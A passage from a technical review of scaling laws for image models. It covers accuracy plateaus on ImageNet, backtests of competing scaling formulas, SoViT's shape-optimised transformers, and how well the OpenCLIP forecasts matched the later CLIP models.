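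Both explanations for the plateau are partly right, but the benchmark causes most of the error. At 97% accuracy, real mistakes can account for at most about 3 of the 9 or 10 points of error on the original labels, and for fewer once the reviewers' corrections are counted. The constant c in the fine-tuning formula was a fairly good estimate of how far accuracy on these labels would rise, but it overstates how often a very large model will fail to recognise what is in a picture.

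### Saturation between pre-training and later tasks

Label faults cannot explain every plateau, because error on the same test levels off at different values after different pre-training. The 2021 formula's 10-shot floors of 12% and 24% showed this. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) studied how much of an improvement on the upstream task carries over to many downstream tasks.

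The study trained few new models and instead collected more than 4,800 that other researchers had trained for their own purposes: 2,974 vision transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (a related design that mixes information between patches without attention) and 249 ResNets. The models had between 10 million and 10 billion parameters and had learned from either JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k. They were tested on 25 downstream tasks, including some with medical images, mostly by few-shot linear evaluation.

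For each task, the team plotted downstream accuracy against upstream accuracy, with one point per model. Models with equal upstream accuracy often differed widely downstream, so an average curve would depend on which models people had trained. The team therefore fitted the upper edge of the points. If one model scores 40% upstream and 70% downstream, and another scores 50% and 76%, a program that flips a coin for each image to choose which model answers will score 45% and 73% on average. Weighting the coin can produce any other point on the straight line between the two models. The best achievable performance is therefore the upper part of the convex hull, the outline formed by a string stretched around all the points.

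They described this edge with a power law in the errors:

E_down = k·(E_up)^α + E_IR,

where E_up and E_down are the upstream and downstream errors, and k, α and E_IR come out of the fit. The last constant is the downstream error that would remain if the model made no upstream errors at all. It plays the same part as the floor c, but the horizontal axis is now upstream error instead of compute. In controlled experiments, the team varied model size, data and training time and found that all of them affected downstream accuracy mainly through upstream accuracy.

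For most tasks the fitted E_IR was far above zero, and for several the downstream accuracy had already stopped rising within the range of the data. The limits for a given task differed between the two pre-training collections, so Abnar and colleagues conclude that a plateau depends on how the upstream and downstream tasks are related, not on the downstream task alone. They also found that the best model for one downstream task could be much worse than the best model for another, even when the two had the same upstream accuracy. An earlier study of 12 data sets had reported a straight-line relation between ImageNet accuracy and downstream accuracy on a rescaled axis. Abnar's team suspects that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies for the bend to show.

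Abnar and colleagues also explain why the 2021 recipe's strong penalty on the final layer, or head, made models worse upstream and better downstream. They argue that a heavily penalised head can store less information, so training pushes that information into the layers below, which the downstream classifier uses. The effect holds only for downstream tasks related to the upstream one. ViT-22B's makers adopted this setting, penalising the head 100 times as strongly as the rest of the model.

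This work is limited as evidence about ImageNet in two ways. The fitted limit is for a model with perfect upstream accuracy, which no model will get near because roughly a fifth of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong. It is therefore a long extrapolation, as sensitive to the shape of the curve as any floor. The experiments also concentrated on few-shot tests, on the grounds that pre-training matters less as the number of downstream examples grows, so they bear much more on the 12% floor of the 10-shot formula than on the 9% floor after fine-tuning with 1.28 million images.

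There is also no general formula that would give the limit for a new pair of tasks. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) covered dozens of papers for the research group Epoch and found no simple universal scaling law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. Upstream loss and downstream performance were closely related when the tasks were similar, but not when they were very different.

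### Data, model size and resolution

The models might also have levelled off because they lacked something other than compute, such as data. At a fixed model size, extra images eventually helped much less. In Zhai and colleagues' fine-tuning results, the longest L/16 runs reached 85.6% with 30 million pre-training images, 88.0% with both 300 million and 1 billion, and 88.5% with 3 billion. ViT-22B was trained on only about a third more distinct images than G/14, and on each of them about three times. Its builders did not test whether more data or longer training would have helped, so a shortage of data remains possible. But a shortage would not easily explain why only ImageNet results levelled off, because the same run improved results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

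Small models' capacity limited their accuracy less than the 2021 results had suggested. Djolonga's team used ViT-22B to teach smaller models, a method known as distillation. They ran the fine-tuned ViT-22B on 500 randomly altered versions of each ImageNet training image and trained the smaller models to reproduce its outputs. B/16, with 86 million parameters, reached 88.6%, compared with 86.6% under the 2021 recipe. L/16 rose from 88.5% to 89.6%, within a point of ViT-22B at the same image resolution, although ViT-22B has about 70 times as many parameters. The curve for small models thus reflected the training recipe as much as their size, though the distillation recipe requires training ViT-22B first.

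Image resolution affects accuracy mainly through the number of patches. B/32 and B/16 have about the same number of parameters, but B/16 cuts a 224-pixel image into four times as many patches and takes four times as many operations. After the longest runs on JFT-3B, B/32 reached a 10-shot accuracy of 70.6% and B/16 reached 76.8%. When Zhai and colleagues enlarged the image from 224 to 448 pixels and scaled the patches to keep their number the same, the 10-shot accuracy of their B model stayed between 64.4% and 64.7%.

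In *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, Shi, Wu and colleagues ran a frozen ViT-B or ViT-L on the same image at several scales and combined the features. The smaller model could then beat ViT-H or ViT-G on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. A linear transformation of its multi-scale features could also approximate the larger model's features well. A small model can therefore get some of the benefits of more parameters by processing images in more detail.

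For the largest models, higher resolution, like greater size, still improves accuracy on harder images after it has almost stopped helping on ImageNet. Raising the fine-tuning resolution from 384 to 560 pixels, which doubles the number of patches, improved ViT-22B's ImageNet accuracy from 90.44% to 90.60% and e/14's by 0.26 points. On ObjectNet, the same change added about 1 point for ViT-22B and 2 for e/14.

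### Models trained without labels

All the Google models above learned from JFT's labels, so they might share a limit that comes from training on labels. Self-supervised models learn from the images alone, for example by producing matching outputs for different crops of one picture. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, is a 7-billion-parameter vision transformer of this type that learned from about 1.7 billion images. Despite the very different objective, a linear classifier on its frozen features reaches 88.4% on ImageNet, within about a point of G/14 (89.0%) and ViT-22B (89.5%).

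The two objectives gave very different results on segmentation. A linear layer on frozen features scores 55.9 on ADE20K with DINOv3 and 34.6 with ViT-22B, which comes near DINOv3 only when researchers fine-tune the whole model. ViT-22B has three times as many parameters, so its training objective must have held it back here. Training a network only to name the main object in a picture does little to make it keep a precise record of what each patch contains. DINOv3's patch-level features also deteriorated over long training runs, even as its ImageNet accuracy kept improving, and its developers had to add a training term that kept the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the model.

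*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), by Fan, Tong and colleagues, tested whether performance saturates on tasks that ImageNet does not cover. The team trained self-supervised models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images and connected each one to a language model, which answered questions about pictures. Accuracy on those questions was still rising at 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, so the study gives no estimate of where, or whether, it would level off. CLIP models trained on the same images gained less from added size.

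## Predicting held-out larger image models from smaller ones

ViT-22B differed in more than size from the models used to fit the 2021 curve. From 2022 onwards, several groups ran backtests, which keep the recipe fixed, on image classifiers. A Google team also used small runs to choose the shape of a large model before training it.

### Four formulas and 72 tests

A formula that fits existing runs closely may still forecast badly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on JFT-300M and tested with 10-shot linear evaluation on ImageNet. They fitted a power law with an error floor to the results for up to 500 million samples seen, then compared its forecasts with the results between 1 and 2 billion, only two to four times beyond the fitted data. Five curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 overlapped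 almost completely on the fitted points. The curve with exponent 0.24 fitted them most closely, but the one with 0.40 gave the best forecast. A curve with a larger exponent needs a higher floor to match the same points, so the closest fit underestimated the error after longer training.

The team compared four formulas. In each, E is the error, x is the number of samples seen, and the other letters are constants:

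| Name | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | E = a·x^(−b) | A straight line on logarithmic axes |
| Power law with floor | E = a·x^(−b) + c | Flattens towards c |
| Shifted power law | E = a·(1/x + g)^b | Flattens towards a·g^b |
| Guessing-level formula | (E − c) / (E₀ − E)^α = a·x^(−b) | Starts near E₀ and flattens towards c |

The last formula was their own proposal. They derived it by writing the error E as a weighted average of the error of random guessing, E₀, which they set in advance rather than fitted, and the floor c. The weights are w/(1 + w) and 1/(1 + w), where w = a·x^(−b). With little data, w is very large and the model does no better than guessing. With a lot of data, w approaches zero and the error approaches the floor. Rearranging gives (E − c)/(E₀ − E) = a·x^(−b). The proposed formula also raises the denominator to a power α, which controls how strongly the guessing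 level affects the curve. At α = 0 the denominator is 1, and the formula becomes the power law with floor.

An artificial problem shows why it helps to account for the error from guessing. Alabdulmohsin's team drew random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled them by which side of a plane they fell on, and flipped 20% of the labels, so no classifier could have an error below 20%. They trained a simple classifier on increasingly large samples. Its error stayed close to the guessing level at first, then fell quickly, and finally followed a power law. The power law with floor extrapolated accurately only after the team discarded the small samples from the first two stages, while the guessing-level formula was accurate with or without them.

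The main backtest used two ResNets, two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, with 32 to 494 million parameters, all trained on JFT-300M or subsets of it. The team measured each model's error on ImageNet and three smaller datasets (CIFAR-100, Birds 200 and Caltech101), with 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class, for 72 tests in total. They fitted each formula to the lower half of the range of samples seen and predicted the upper half, so they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 2. The guessing-level formula had the smallest prediction error in more than 70% of the tests.

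Each of these curves tracks one model of fixed size as it trains on more images, so the backtest predicts the effect of longer training rather than of a larger model. Within each family, the larger model also had the larger exponent, so a curve fitted to one size cannot simply be reused for the next.

### A power law with bends

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws end to end. With one bend, their formula is

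E = c + a·x^(−b₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−b₁·f).

When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the error above the floor falls with exponent b₀. When x is well above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f) and the exponent becomes b₀ + b₁. The constant f sets how sharp the bend is. Each additional bend adds a bracket with its own three constants. Unlike the four formulas above, this one can describe an error that rises for a while before falling again.

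This flexibility requires fitting more constants, six with a single bend compared with three for a power law with floor. As Caballero's team acknowledged, the formula can follow any smooth curve if it has enough bends, so a good fit is not evidence for it. To choose the number of bends, they recommended holding back the largest of the fitting runs as a validation set, separate from the runs reserved for the final test.

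They repeated the 72 image tests. The formula with bends gave the best forecast in 50, the guessing-level formula in 10, the shifted power law in 7, the power law with floor in 3 and the plain power law in 2. The table shows the errors for 10-shot ImageNet classification. The measure is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual error rates, which for small values is roughly the miss as a percentage of the error rate:

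| Model | Power law | With floor | Shifted | Guessing level | With bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 12.7 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-Mixer B/16 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MLP-Mixer L/16 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If the actual error is 30%, the plain power law's relative miss of 4.6% is 1.4 percentage points, the guessing-level formula's 1.4% is 0.4 points, and the 0.6% miss after adding bends is 0.2 points. For ViT-B/16, switching from the power law to the guessing-level formula therefore made a practical difference, and adding bends made a much smaller one.

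The first two columns are identical, so the fitted floor was zero in all six cases. This is probably because these learning curves bend twice on logarithmic axes, steepening as the model starts to do better than guessing and flattening as it nears its limit. A formula that can only flatten fits both bends with a nearly straight line, which gives a floor of zero.

On Caltech101, however, the formula with bends missed by as much as 21% of the error rate, and a plain power law beat it in five of the six tests on MLP-Mixers. Caballero's team also got the errors of the older formulas from Alabdulmohsin's team instead of refitting those formulas with its own procedure, so part of the gap may come from the fitting method. In his literature review, Villalobos still judged the guessing-level formula and the formula with bends to be the best available descriptions of the two ends of the power law.

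Caballero and colleagues also ran a check that Zhai's team had not reported. They held out the largest points on the compute frontier of the 2021 vision transformers and predicted them from the smaller ones. For 10-shot error, the 2021 formula missed by 1.5% of the error rate and the formula with bends by 0.9%. At an error rate of 15%, the larger of these misses is about 0.2 points. For fine-tuning error, the misses were 0.57% and 0.54%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of either. The 2021 formula therefore predicted the held-out points well, and the choice of formula made little difference.

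Most of the 72 tests do not show how well long-range forecasts work. Caballero's team also predicted MLP-Mixer runs on ImageNet with more than 10 times as much data as the largest fitted run, and the predictions closely match the results in their plots. But no formula can predict a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. They demonstrated this with a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples, but their formula predicted the later results only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs to average, the fit still needed training sets of up to about 415 examples.

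For image models, the bend that matters most is usually the flattening towards the floor, so the same limit applies to floors estimated from small runs. A single fitted curve also doesn't show this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for estimating scaling laws produce one best estimate, not a range of plausible curves.

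### Size, data and training time together

The 2022 backtests varied one quantity at a time. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula for curves with bends to cover several quantities at once. On logarithmic axes, the extended formula describes flat surfaces joined by smooth folds. Extra terms represent overfitting and badly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate.

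One of their tests used the 2021 results for vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, in which the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training time all varied. On held-out runs, the new formula's forecasts missed by 1.7% of the error rate for ImageNet and 4.0% for bird species. The only formula in this test from other researchers was designed for language models that train repeatedly on limited text, and its forecasts missed by about a quarter of the error rate or more.

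The other competitors were simplified versions of the team's own formula. All of them can approximate the same range of surfaces, but their ImageNet forecasts were off by 4.6%, 3.4% and 2.2%. The error fell as the team built in more assumptions about how the surface behaves, such as a floor that depends only on whichever resource is in short supply. How a formula behaves between and beyond the data points therefore matters as much as how flexible it is.

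The full formula gave the best forecast in 14 of 23 image tests. The comparison left out the guessing-level formula, so it does not show whether the full formula would beat it. The team's experiments on an artificial task also confirmed the older limit, since forecasts past a bend in the curve were accurate only when the fit included runs close to the bend.

### Estimating how much data a target needs

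Many developers ask the reverse question and want to know how many images they must collect to reach a given accuracy. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested forecasts of this kind at NVIDIA. They trained ResNets on growing shares of a data set, fitted four curves with three constants each, and predicted accuracy on the larger shares. The curves were a power law with a constant, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root (a ratio that levels off as data grows). The misses, in points of accuracy, were:

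| Data set | Share used in the fit | Largest extrapolation factor | Power law | Logarithm | Arctangent | Algebraic root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 10 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | 20% | 5 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 10 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 5 | 29.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 40.3 |
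| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Every curve was far more accurate at a factor of 2 than at a factor of 10. The smallest fits had 4 or 5 data points, compared with 15 or 17 for the largest, so extrapolation distance does not explain the whole difference. At a factor of 10, the choice of curve could change the error from 3 points to 60. The arctangent gave the best forecast in every row, although the theoretical reasons to expect a power law are stronger than any for an arctangent.

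Small errors in predicted accuracy become large errors in estimated data because the curve is nearly flat. On ImageNet, the ResNet needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to runs with up to 600,000 images were off by 1 to 6 points when predicting the accuracy at 900,000. When Mahmood's team used the same curves to estimate the number of images needed, the estimates were off by 120,000 to 310,000, and the worst was 34% too low. A rough calculation gives errors of the same scale. If top-1 error falls with the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet, then at 33% error one point of accuracy corresponds to about 88,000 images.

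Each curve also tended to err in one direction. The power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root usually underestimated how many images were needed. Mahmood and colleagues recommended using one of these with a correction factor learned from earlier tasks, and planning for up to five rounds of collection with a new fit after each. Collecting in rounds helps because each round reduces how far the next forecast must extrapolate.

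### SoViT: designing a large model from small runs

In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) used small runs to predict the best shape for a vision transformer at a given compute budget, then built it. They considered three dimensions: width, the length of the vector that represents each patch; depth, the number of layers; and MLP size, the width of the hidden layer in the small network that processes each patch's vector separately within every layer.

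For one dimension s and compute t, they assumed that

E = A·s^(−p) + (B·s^q + D)·t^(−r) + c.

The first term is the error from a model that is too small, and it shrinks as s grows. The term with B grows with s, because a larger model sees fewer images for the same compute. For a fixed t, error therefore falls and then rises as s increases. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best value,

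s* = (A·p·t^r / (B·q))^(1/(p+q)),

which grows with compute as t^(r/(p+q)). The team needed this exponent for each dimension.

To fit the formula, they started from a large reference shape with width 1,968, depth 40 and MLP size 6,144. They reduced one dimension at a time to six smaller values and kept the other two large, so that only the reduced dimension limited performance. They trained each model for 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of 128 images. They left the reference shape out of the fit, and in their plot its measured 10-shot ImageNet errors agreed with the formula's predictions. This was a short extrapolation, though. The largest fitted values were 1,648 for width, 24 for depth and 3,072 for MLP size, so the held-out shape was at most twice as large in any dimension.

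The exponents were about 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for MLP size. Because exponents don't determine the starting shape, the team also trained small models with every combination of four widths, four depths and four MLP sizes, and picked an efficient one to scale up. They divided any increase in compute equally between the three dimensions on a logarithmic scale, so ten times as much compute makes the MLP size about 1.6 times larger, the depth 1.4 times and the width 1.2 times, and the number of parameters grows about 2.5-fold. The procedure took 115 experiments, while the study behind Chinchilla, a language model, had needed more than 400 to optimise the number of parameters alone.

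The team then chose a shape for the compute that had gone into g/14, the billion-parameter model from 2021. The result was SoViT-400m/14 (the name stands for "shape-optimised vision transformer"), with width 1,152, depth 27 and MLP size 4,304. It has less than half of g/14's parameters and trained on 40 billion images instead of 16 billion, repeats included. After fine-tuning on 518-pixel images, the models compared as follows:

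| Model | Parameters | Billion operations per image | ImageNet accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoViT-400m/14 | 0.43 billion | 1,374 | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| g/14 | 1.01 billion | 3,208 | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| G/14 | 1.88 billion | 5,668 | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The prediction for SoViT-400m/14 was a long extrapolation in compute but almost no extrapolation in model size. The largest model in the fit had about 1.2 billion parameters and saw 256 million images, so SoViT-400m/14 used more than 50 times as much compute (roughly, parameters times images) as any fitted run. The sweep already included models larger than SoViT-400m/14.

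The fine-tuned ImageNet scores are weak evidence that the predicted shape was right, because they lie on the plateau near 90%. In the 10-shot results, which leave more room for differences, SoViT-400m/14 reached 84.1%, g/14 reached 84.0% and L/16 reached 81.5%. Training SoViT-400m/14 took 230,000 TPUv3 core-hours, or about 9,600 core-days. The 2021 formula gives a 10-shot error of 15.4% for that much compute, and SoViT's was 15.9%. The new shape therefore reached about the same error at this training compute, but with a smaller model that needs less than half as much compute to run.

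A second model, SoViT-150m/14, tested the shape more directly. The method predicted its shape for the compute used to train a B/14 model on 4 billion images. SoViT-150m/14 is larger than B/14 and scored 78.5% in 10-shot evaluation, against 76.6% for B/14. A model the size of SoViT-150m/14 but with B/14's proportions scored between the two, so both size and shape contributed. The team also changed one dimension at a time, adjusting the training time to keep compute constant, and found that small departures from the predicted shape could lower accuracy noticeably, especially changes in width.

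Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had chosen the shape using ImageNet error, and it worked better on some other tasks than on others. SoViT-400m/14 came within 0.2 points of g/14 in zero-shot ImageNet classification (82.2% against 82.4%) and beat it by a point on ObjectNet with a linear classifier. On GQA, a set of questions about pictures, it scored 56.0%, closer to L/16's 55.3% than to g/14's 58.0%. On panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region, it scored 43.7, against 43.5 for L/16 and 44.8 for g/14. They suggested that the best shape for such tasks may be different and left the question to later work.

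## CLIP models: the OpenCLIP forecasts and the models trained afterwards

Researchers mostly tested scaling laws for image classifiers with backtests, or by comparing an old curve with a model built years later. For CLIP models, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, December 2022) gave predicted accuracies for specific larger models, two of which were later trained.

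The researchers used OpenCLIP, open-source code for training CLIP models, and data from LAION, a non-profit that collects links to captioned images on the web. OpenAI had kept private the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train the original CLIP, so outsiders could not vary the amount of that data. LAION-2B, the English part of LAION's largest collection, contains 2.3 billion pairs.

### A straight line through 29 runs

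The team trained B/32, B/16 and L/14 networks on every combination of three data sets (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs) and three training lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen). They had enough compute for only one run each of the two larger networks, H/14 with 34 billion samples and g/14 with 13 billion. The 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours, including 230,000 for H/14. The largest run used about 290 times as much compute as the smallest.

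Longer training helped less on the smaller datasets, where a model sees each pair more often. In 34 billion samples, it sees each of 80 million pairs 425 times. Extending training from 13 to 34 billion samples raised L/14's ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points on 400 million pairs and by 2.1 points on LAION-2B. Extra data helped only with long training. After 13 billion samples, B/32 scored 62.5% when trained on LAION-2B and 63.2% when trained on the 400 million pairs. After 34 billion, it scored 66.5% and 64.1%, respectively.

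Cherti's team divided the compute axis into bins, kept the best model in each bin, and fitted a straight line to those models on logarithmic axes. This is a pure power law without an error floor. For zero-shot ImageNet error the exponent was 0.11, so halving the error would take roughly 550 times as much compute. They did not publish the other constant, but their forecasts are enough to recover it:

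E = 0.219·C^(−0.111),

where C is compute as a multiple of what the H/14 run used. The formula gives H/14 an accuracy of 78.1%, and its measured accuracy was 78.0%. It gives 76.8% for the g/14 run, which scored 76.7%, and 76.1% for the longest L/14 run, which scored 75.2%.

Leaving out the floor was more reasonable here than it would have been for fine-tuned classifiers. The best model still had an error of 22%, more than twice the 9 or 10% at which fine-tuned models stall, partly because of faulty and ambiguous labels. Cherti and colleagues knew that other studies had found saturation and claimed only that they could extrapolate to scales close to those they had measured.

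The upper end of the line also depends on two runs that had problems during training. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that the loss of L/14, H/14 and g/14 began to rise about halfway through training and never recovered. Switching to bfloat16, a number format with a wider range, solved the problem. The team had chosen the short schedule for g/14 so it could look for a fix using less compute, and it doubled that model's batch size partway through the run.

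### The forecasts and the results

The table gives forecasts for models the team had not trained. Each extrapolation factor is the model's compute divided by that of H/14 at 34 billion samples, the largest run in the fit. The COCO columns show image retrieval, in which a model ranks a set of photographs by how well they match a caption. The score is the share of captions for which the right photograph ranks in the top five.

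| Model | Samples seen | Extrapolation factor | ImageNet forecast | ImageNet result | COCO forecast | COCO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g/14 | 34 billion | 1.5 | 79.11% | 78.4–78.5% | 74.48% | – |
| G/14 | 34 billion | 2.8 | 80.47% | 80.1% (39 billion samples) | 75.68% | 74.9% (39 billion samples) |
| H/14 | 68 billion | 2.0 | 79.73% | – | 75.03% | – |
| g/14 | 68 billion | 3.0 | 80.66% | – | 75.85% | – |
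| G/14 | 68 billion | 5.6 | 81.92% | – | 76.99% | – |

The g/14 run is a better test because its settings were close to those behind the fitted line. LAION trained it on 34.5 billion samples from LAION-2B in batches of 88,800 pairs. Its accuracy is 78.4% according to the model card and 78.5% according to OpenCLIP's own list, as quoted in a reply to the user AlexWortega. The forecast was 0.6 to 0.7 points too high.

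That error is small, given that two B/32 runs with identical settings had scored 63.28% and 63.67%. But the extrapolation was also short. The scaling law predicted that g/14 would beat H/14 by 1.1 points, and the actual margin was about half a point, so guessing that the two models would score the same would have been slightly more accurate. Beaumont had predicted in September 2022, without giving a number, that g/14 would overtake H/14 if it trained for as long, and it narrowly did.

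### What the G/14 result is evidence for

*Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023), published on 24 January 2023, reported that G/14 had reached 80.1%. Training would have taken about three weeks at the reported processing speeds, so it may have begun after the forecasts came out. Wortsman also co-wrote the paper that contained the forecasts.

The 80.47% forecast assumed 34 billion samples, but the released model's name indicates 39 billion (LAION, 2023). If error is proportional to compute to the power −0.111, using 39/34 times as much compute multiplies the error by 0.985. This lowers the predicted error from 19.53% to 19.24% and raises the forecast to about 80.8%. The extrapolation factor rises to 3.2. The adjusted forecast was 0.7 points too high, about the same miss as for g/14. It was still far closer than assuming no improvement over H/14, which would have been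 2.1 points too low.

The adjustment treats all 39 billion samples as equal, which they were not. Wortsman's team trained G/14 in a way that none of the earlier runs had used:

- For the first 32 billion samples, the team removed a random half of each image's patches, a method called FLIP that saves a lot of compute. The model reached 79.07%.
- The team then continued training on whole images three times with different settings, for 2 billion, 4 billion and 0.7 billion samples. The resulting models scored 79.43%, 79.45% and 79.2%.
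- Averaging the parameters of these three models gave 80.1%.

The samples in these steps add up to 38.7 billion, which explains the 39 billion in the name, though no single model trained on that many. The model that scored 79.43% had seen 34 billion samples, the number used in the forecast, and fell 1.04 points short of the predicted 80.47%. Cherti and colleagues describe no averaging for the models used to fit the line, so part of the agreement between 80.1% and 80.47% comes from averaging, which the line did not cover.

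Counting compute instead of samples makes the forecast look too low. If a half-masked image takes about half the work of a whole one, G/14's training was equivalent to roughly 23 billion ordinary samples, for which the line predicts 79.6%, half a point below the final result. The batch size of 160,000 pairs may also have helped. In Cherti's control experiments, raising it from 32,000–38,000 to 64,000 or more added 0.2 to 0.5 points. The forecast was therefore accurate to within about a point by either count, but we can't tell from this result whether the true curve was already bending away from the straight line.

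### Retrieval and other test sets

The COCO forecast was slightly less accurate. Adjusted to 39 billion samples, it becomes 75.9%, one point above the measured 74.9%. The line had predicted that G/14 would improve on H/14's 73.4% by 2.3 points at 34 billion samples, but the actual improvement was 1.5 points.

The scaling law did better on five variants of ImageNet (V2, R, Sketch, ObjectNet and A). Cherti's team fitted an exponent of 0.13 to the average error on these sets but published no forecast for G/14. Applying that exponent to H/14's average accuracy of 71.1% gives 75.2% for G/14 at 39 billion samples, and the five scores that Wortsman reports average 75.4%. Nearly half of the gain from H/14 to G/14 came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 69.3%.

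Averages like these hide tasks on which larger models did no better or did worse. From H/14 to G/14, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.5% on SUN397, a collection of scenes, and from 72.9% to 71.6% on handwritten digits. Across the 35 classification tasks that Cherti's team used, average accuracy was 56.5% for g/14 trained on 13 billion samples and 56.4% for H/14, which had used 1.7 times as much compute. On photographs of the retina, B/32 scored 73.4% and H/14 23.8%. Zero-shot accuracy on such a task depends heavily on whether captions on the web ever described it, which a smooth curve for ImageNet doesn't show.

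The forecasts for 68 billion samples seem never to have been tested. *Benchmark Results*, a page of OpenCLIP's documentation, lists the released LAION-2B models but no run of that length. It also lists EVA02-E/14+, an EVA-CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, with an accuracy of 82.0%, almost exactly the 81.92% forecast for G/14. The match doesn't test the forecast, because EVA02-E/14+ is a different network and EVA-CLIP models start from image networks that have already been trained.

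### Exponents that depend on the training data

Cherti's team also fitted lines to OpenAI's original CLIP models, which have the same B/32, B/16 and L/14 architectures. Whether the OpenAI or OpenCLIP models had the steeper slope depended on the task. In the table, a larger exponent means that error fell faster.

| Test | LAION data | OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 |
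| Five ImageNet variants, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| COCO image retrieval | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Since the architectures were identical and the recipes similar, Cherti and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the difference. OpenAI's method of collecting pairs may have favoured images like those in ImageNet. LAION had used OpenAI's B/32 model to keep only the pairs whose image and text vectors matched, and this filtering may suit retrieval better. They didn't test this explanation, though their experiments on batch size ruled out the largest remaining difference in the recipes.

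Part of the gap in the ImageNet exponents comes from how the team fitted the lines. OpenAI had released only three such vision transformers, all trained on 13 billion samples, while the LAION line mixes training lengths. A line fitted to the same three architectures, trained for 13 billion samples on 400 million LAION pairs, has an exponent of about 0.125. A real difference remains, but it is smaller than the gap between 0.11 and 0.16.

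A small difference in slope has a large effect on forecasts. Extending OpenAI's line to the compute of G/14 at 34 billion samples, 16 times that of the largest OpenAI model in the fit, gives an accuracy of about 84.5%, while the LAION line gives 80.5%. The forecast for the same network and compute therefore differs by 4 points depending on which collection of web images the fitted models were trained on. The published forecasts missed by only 0.4 to 1 point.

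### Better data at the same model size

Later CLIP models were more accurate than the LAION line predicts for their compute. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, list zero-shot results for several L/14 models, all on 224-pixel images. The last column gives the estimated compute needed to reach each model's accuracy on the LAION line, as a multiple of the compute the model used.

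| L/14 model | Training pairs | Samples seen | ImageNet accuracy | Compute needed on the LAION line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 75.2% | 0.7 times |
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million, private | 13 billion | 75.5% | 2 times |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | 79.2% | 9 times |
| MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 13 billion | 79.2% | 9 times |
| EVA-CLIP | 2 billion | 4 billion | 79.8% | – |
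| Data filtering networks | 2 billion | 13 billion | 81.4% | 25 times |

The multiples are rough because the line is shallow. Near 80% accuracy, one extra point takes about 1.6 times as much compute. Even so, DataComp and data filtering networks, two methods for choosing training pairs, improved accuracy by 4 and 6 points over OpenCLIP's L/14 with less than half as many samples. Data filtering networks use a neural network to select the pairs.

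I leave the EVA-CLIP model's multiple blank because the model started from an image network already trained with ImageNet images, so its 4 billion samples understate its compute. The filtering network had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and COCO, so it may have preferred pairs that resemble the test images.

Larger models improved similarly. OpenCLIP's documentation gives accuracies of 78.0% for H/14 trained on LAION-2B and 83.4% for H/14 trained on 5 billion pairs selected by a filtering network, both at 224 pixels. On the trend line for LAION models, that improvement would take about 13 times as much compute. G/14 reached 80.1% on LAION-2B and 83.1% on DataComp's pairs. The DataComp model used 336-pixel images and the CLIPA recipe, which shortens the image and text inputs for most of the training.

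Labelled data made an even bigger difference. CoCa, a Google model that Wortsman lists beside G/14, reached 86.3% after 33 billion samples, though with 576-pixel images. Its training data included captions made from JFT-3B labels, and 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have a counterpart in JFT. Cherti and colleagues cited this overlap to explain why their forecast of 79.1% for g/14 looked modest.

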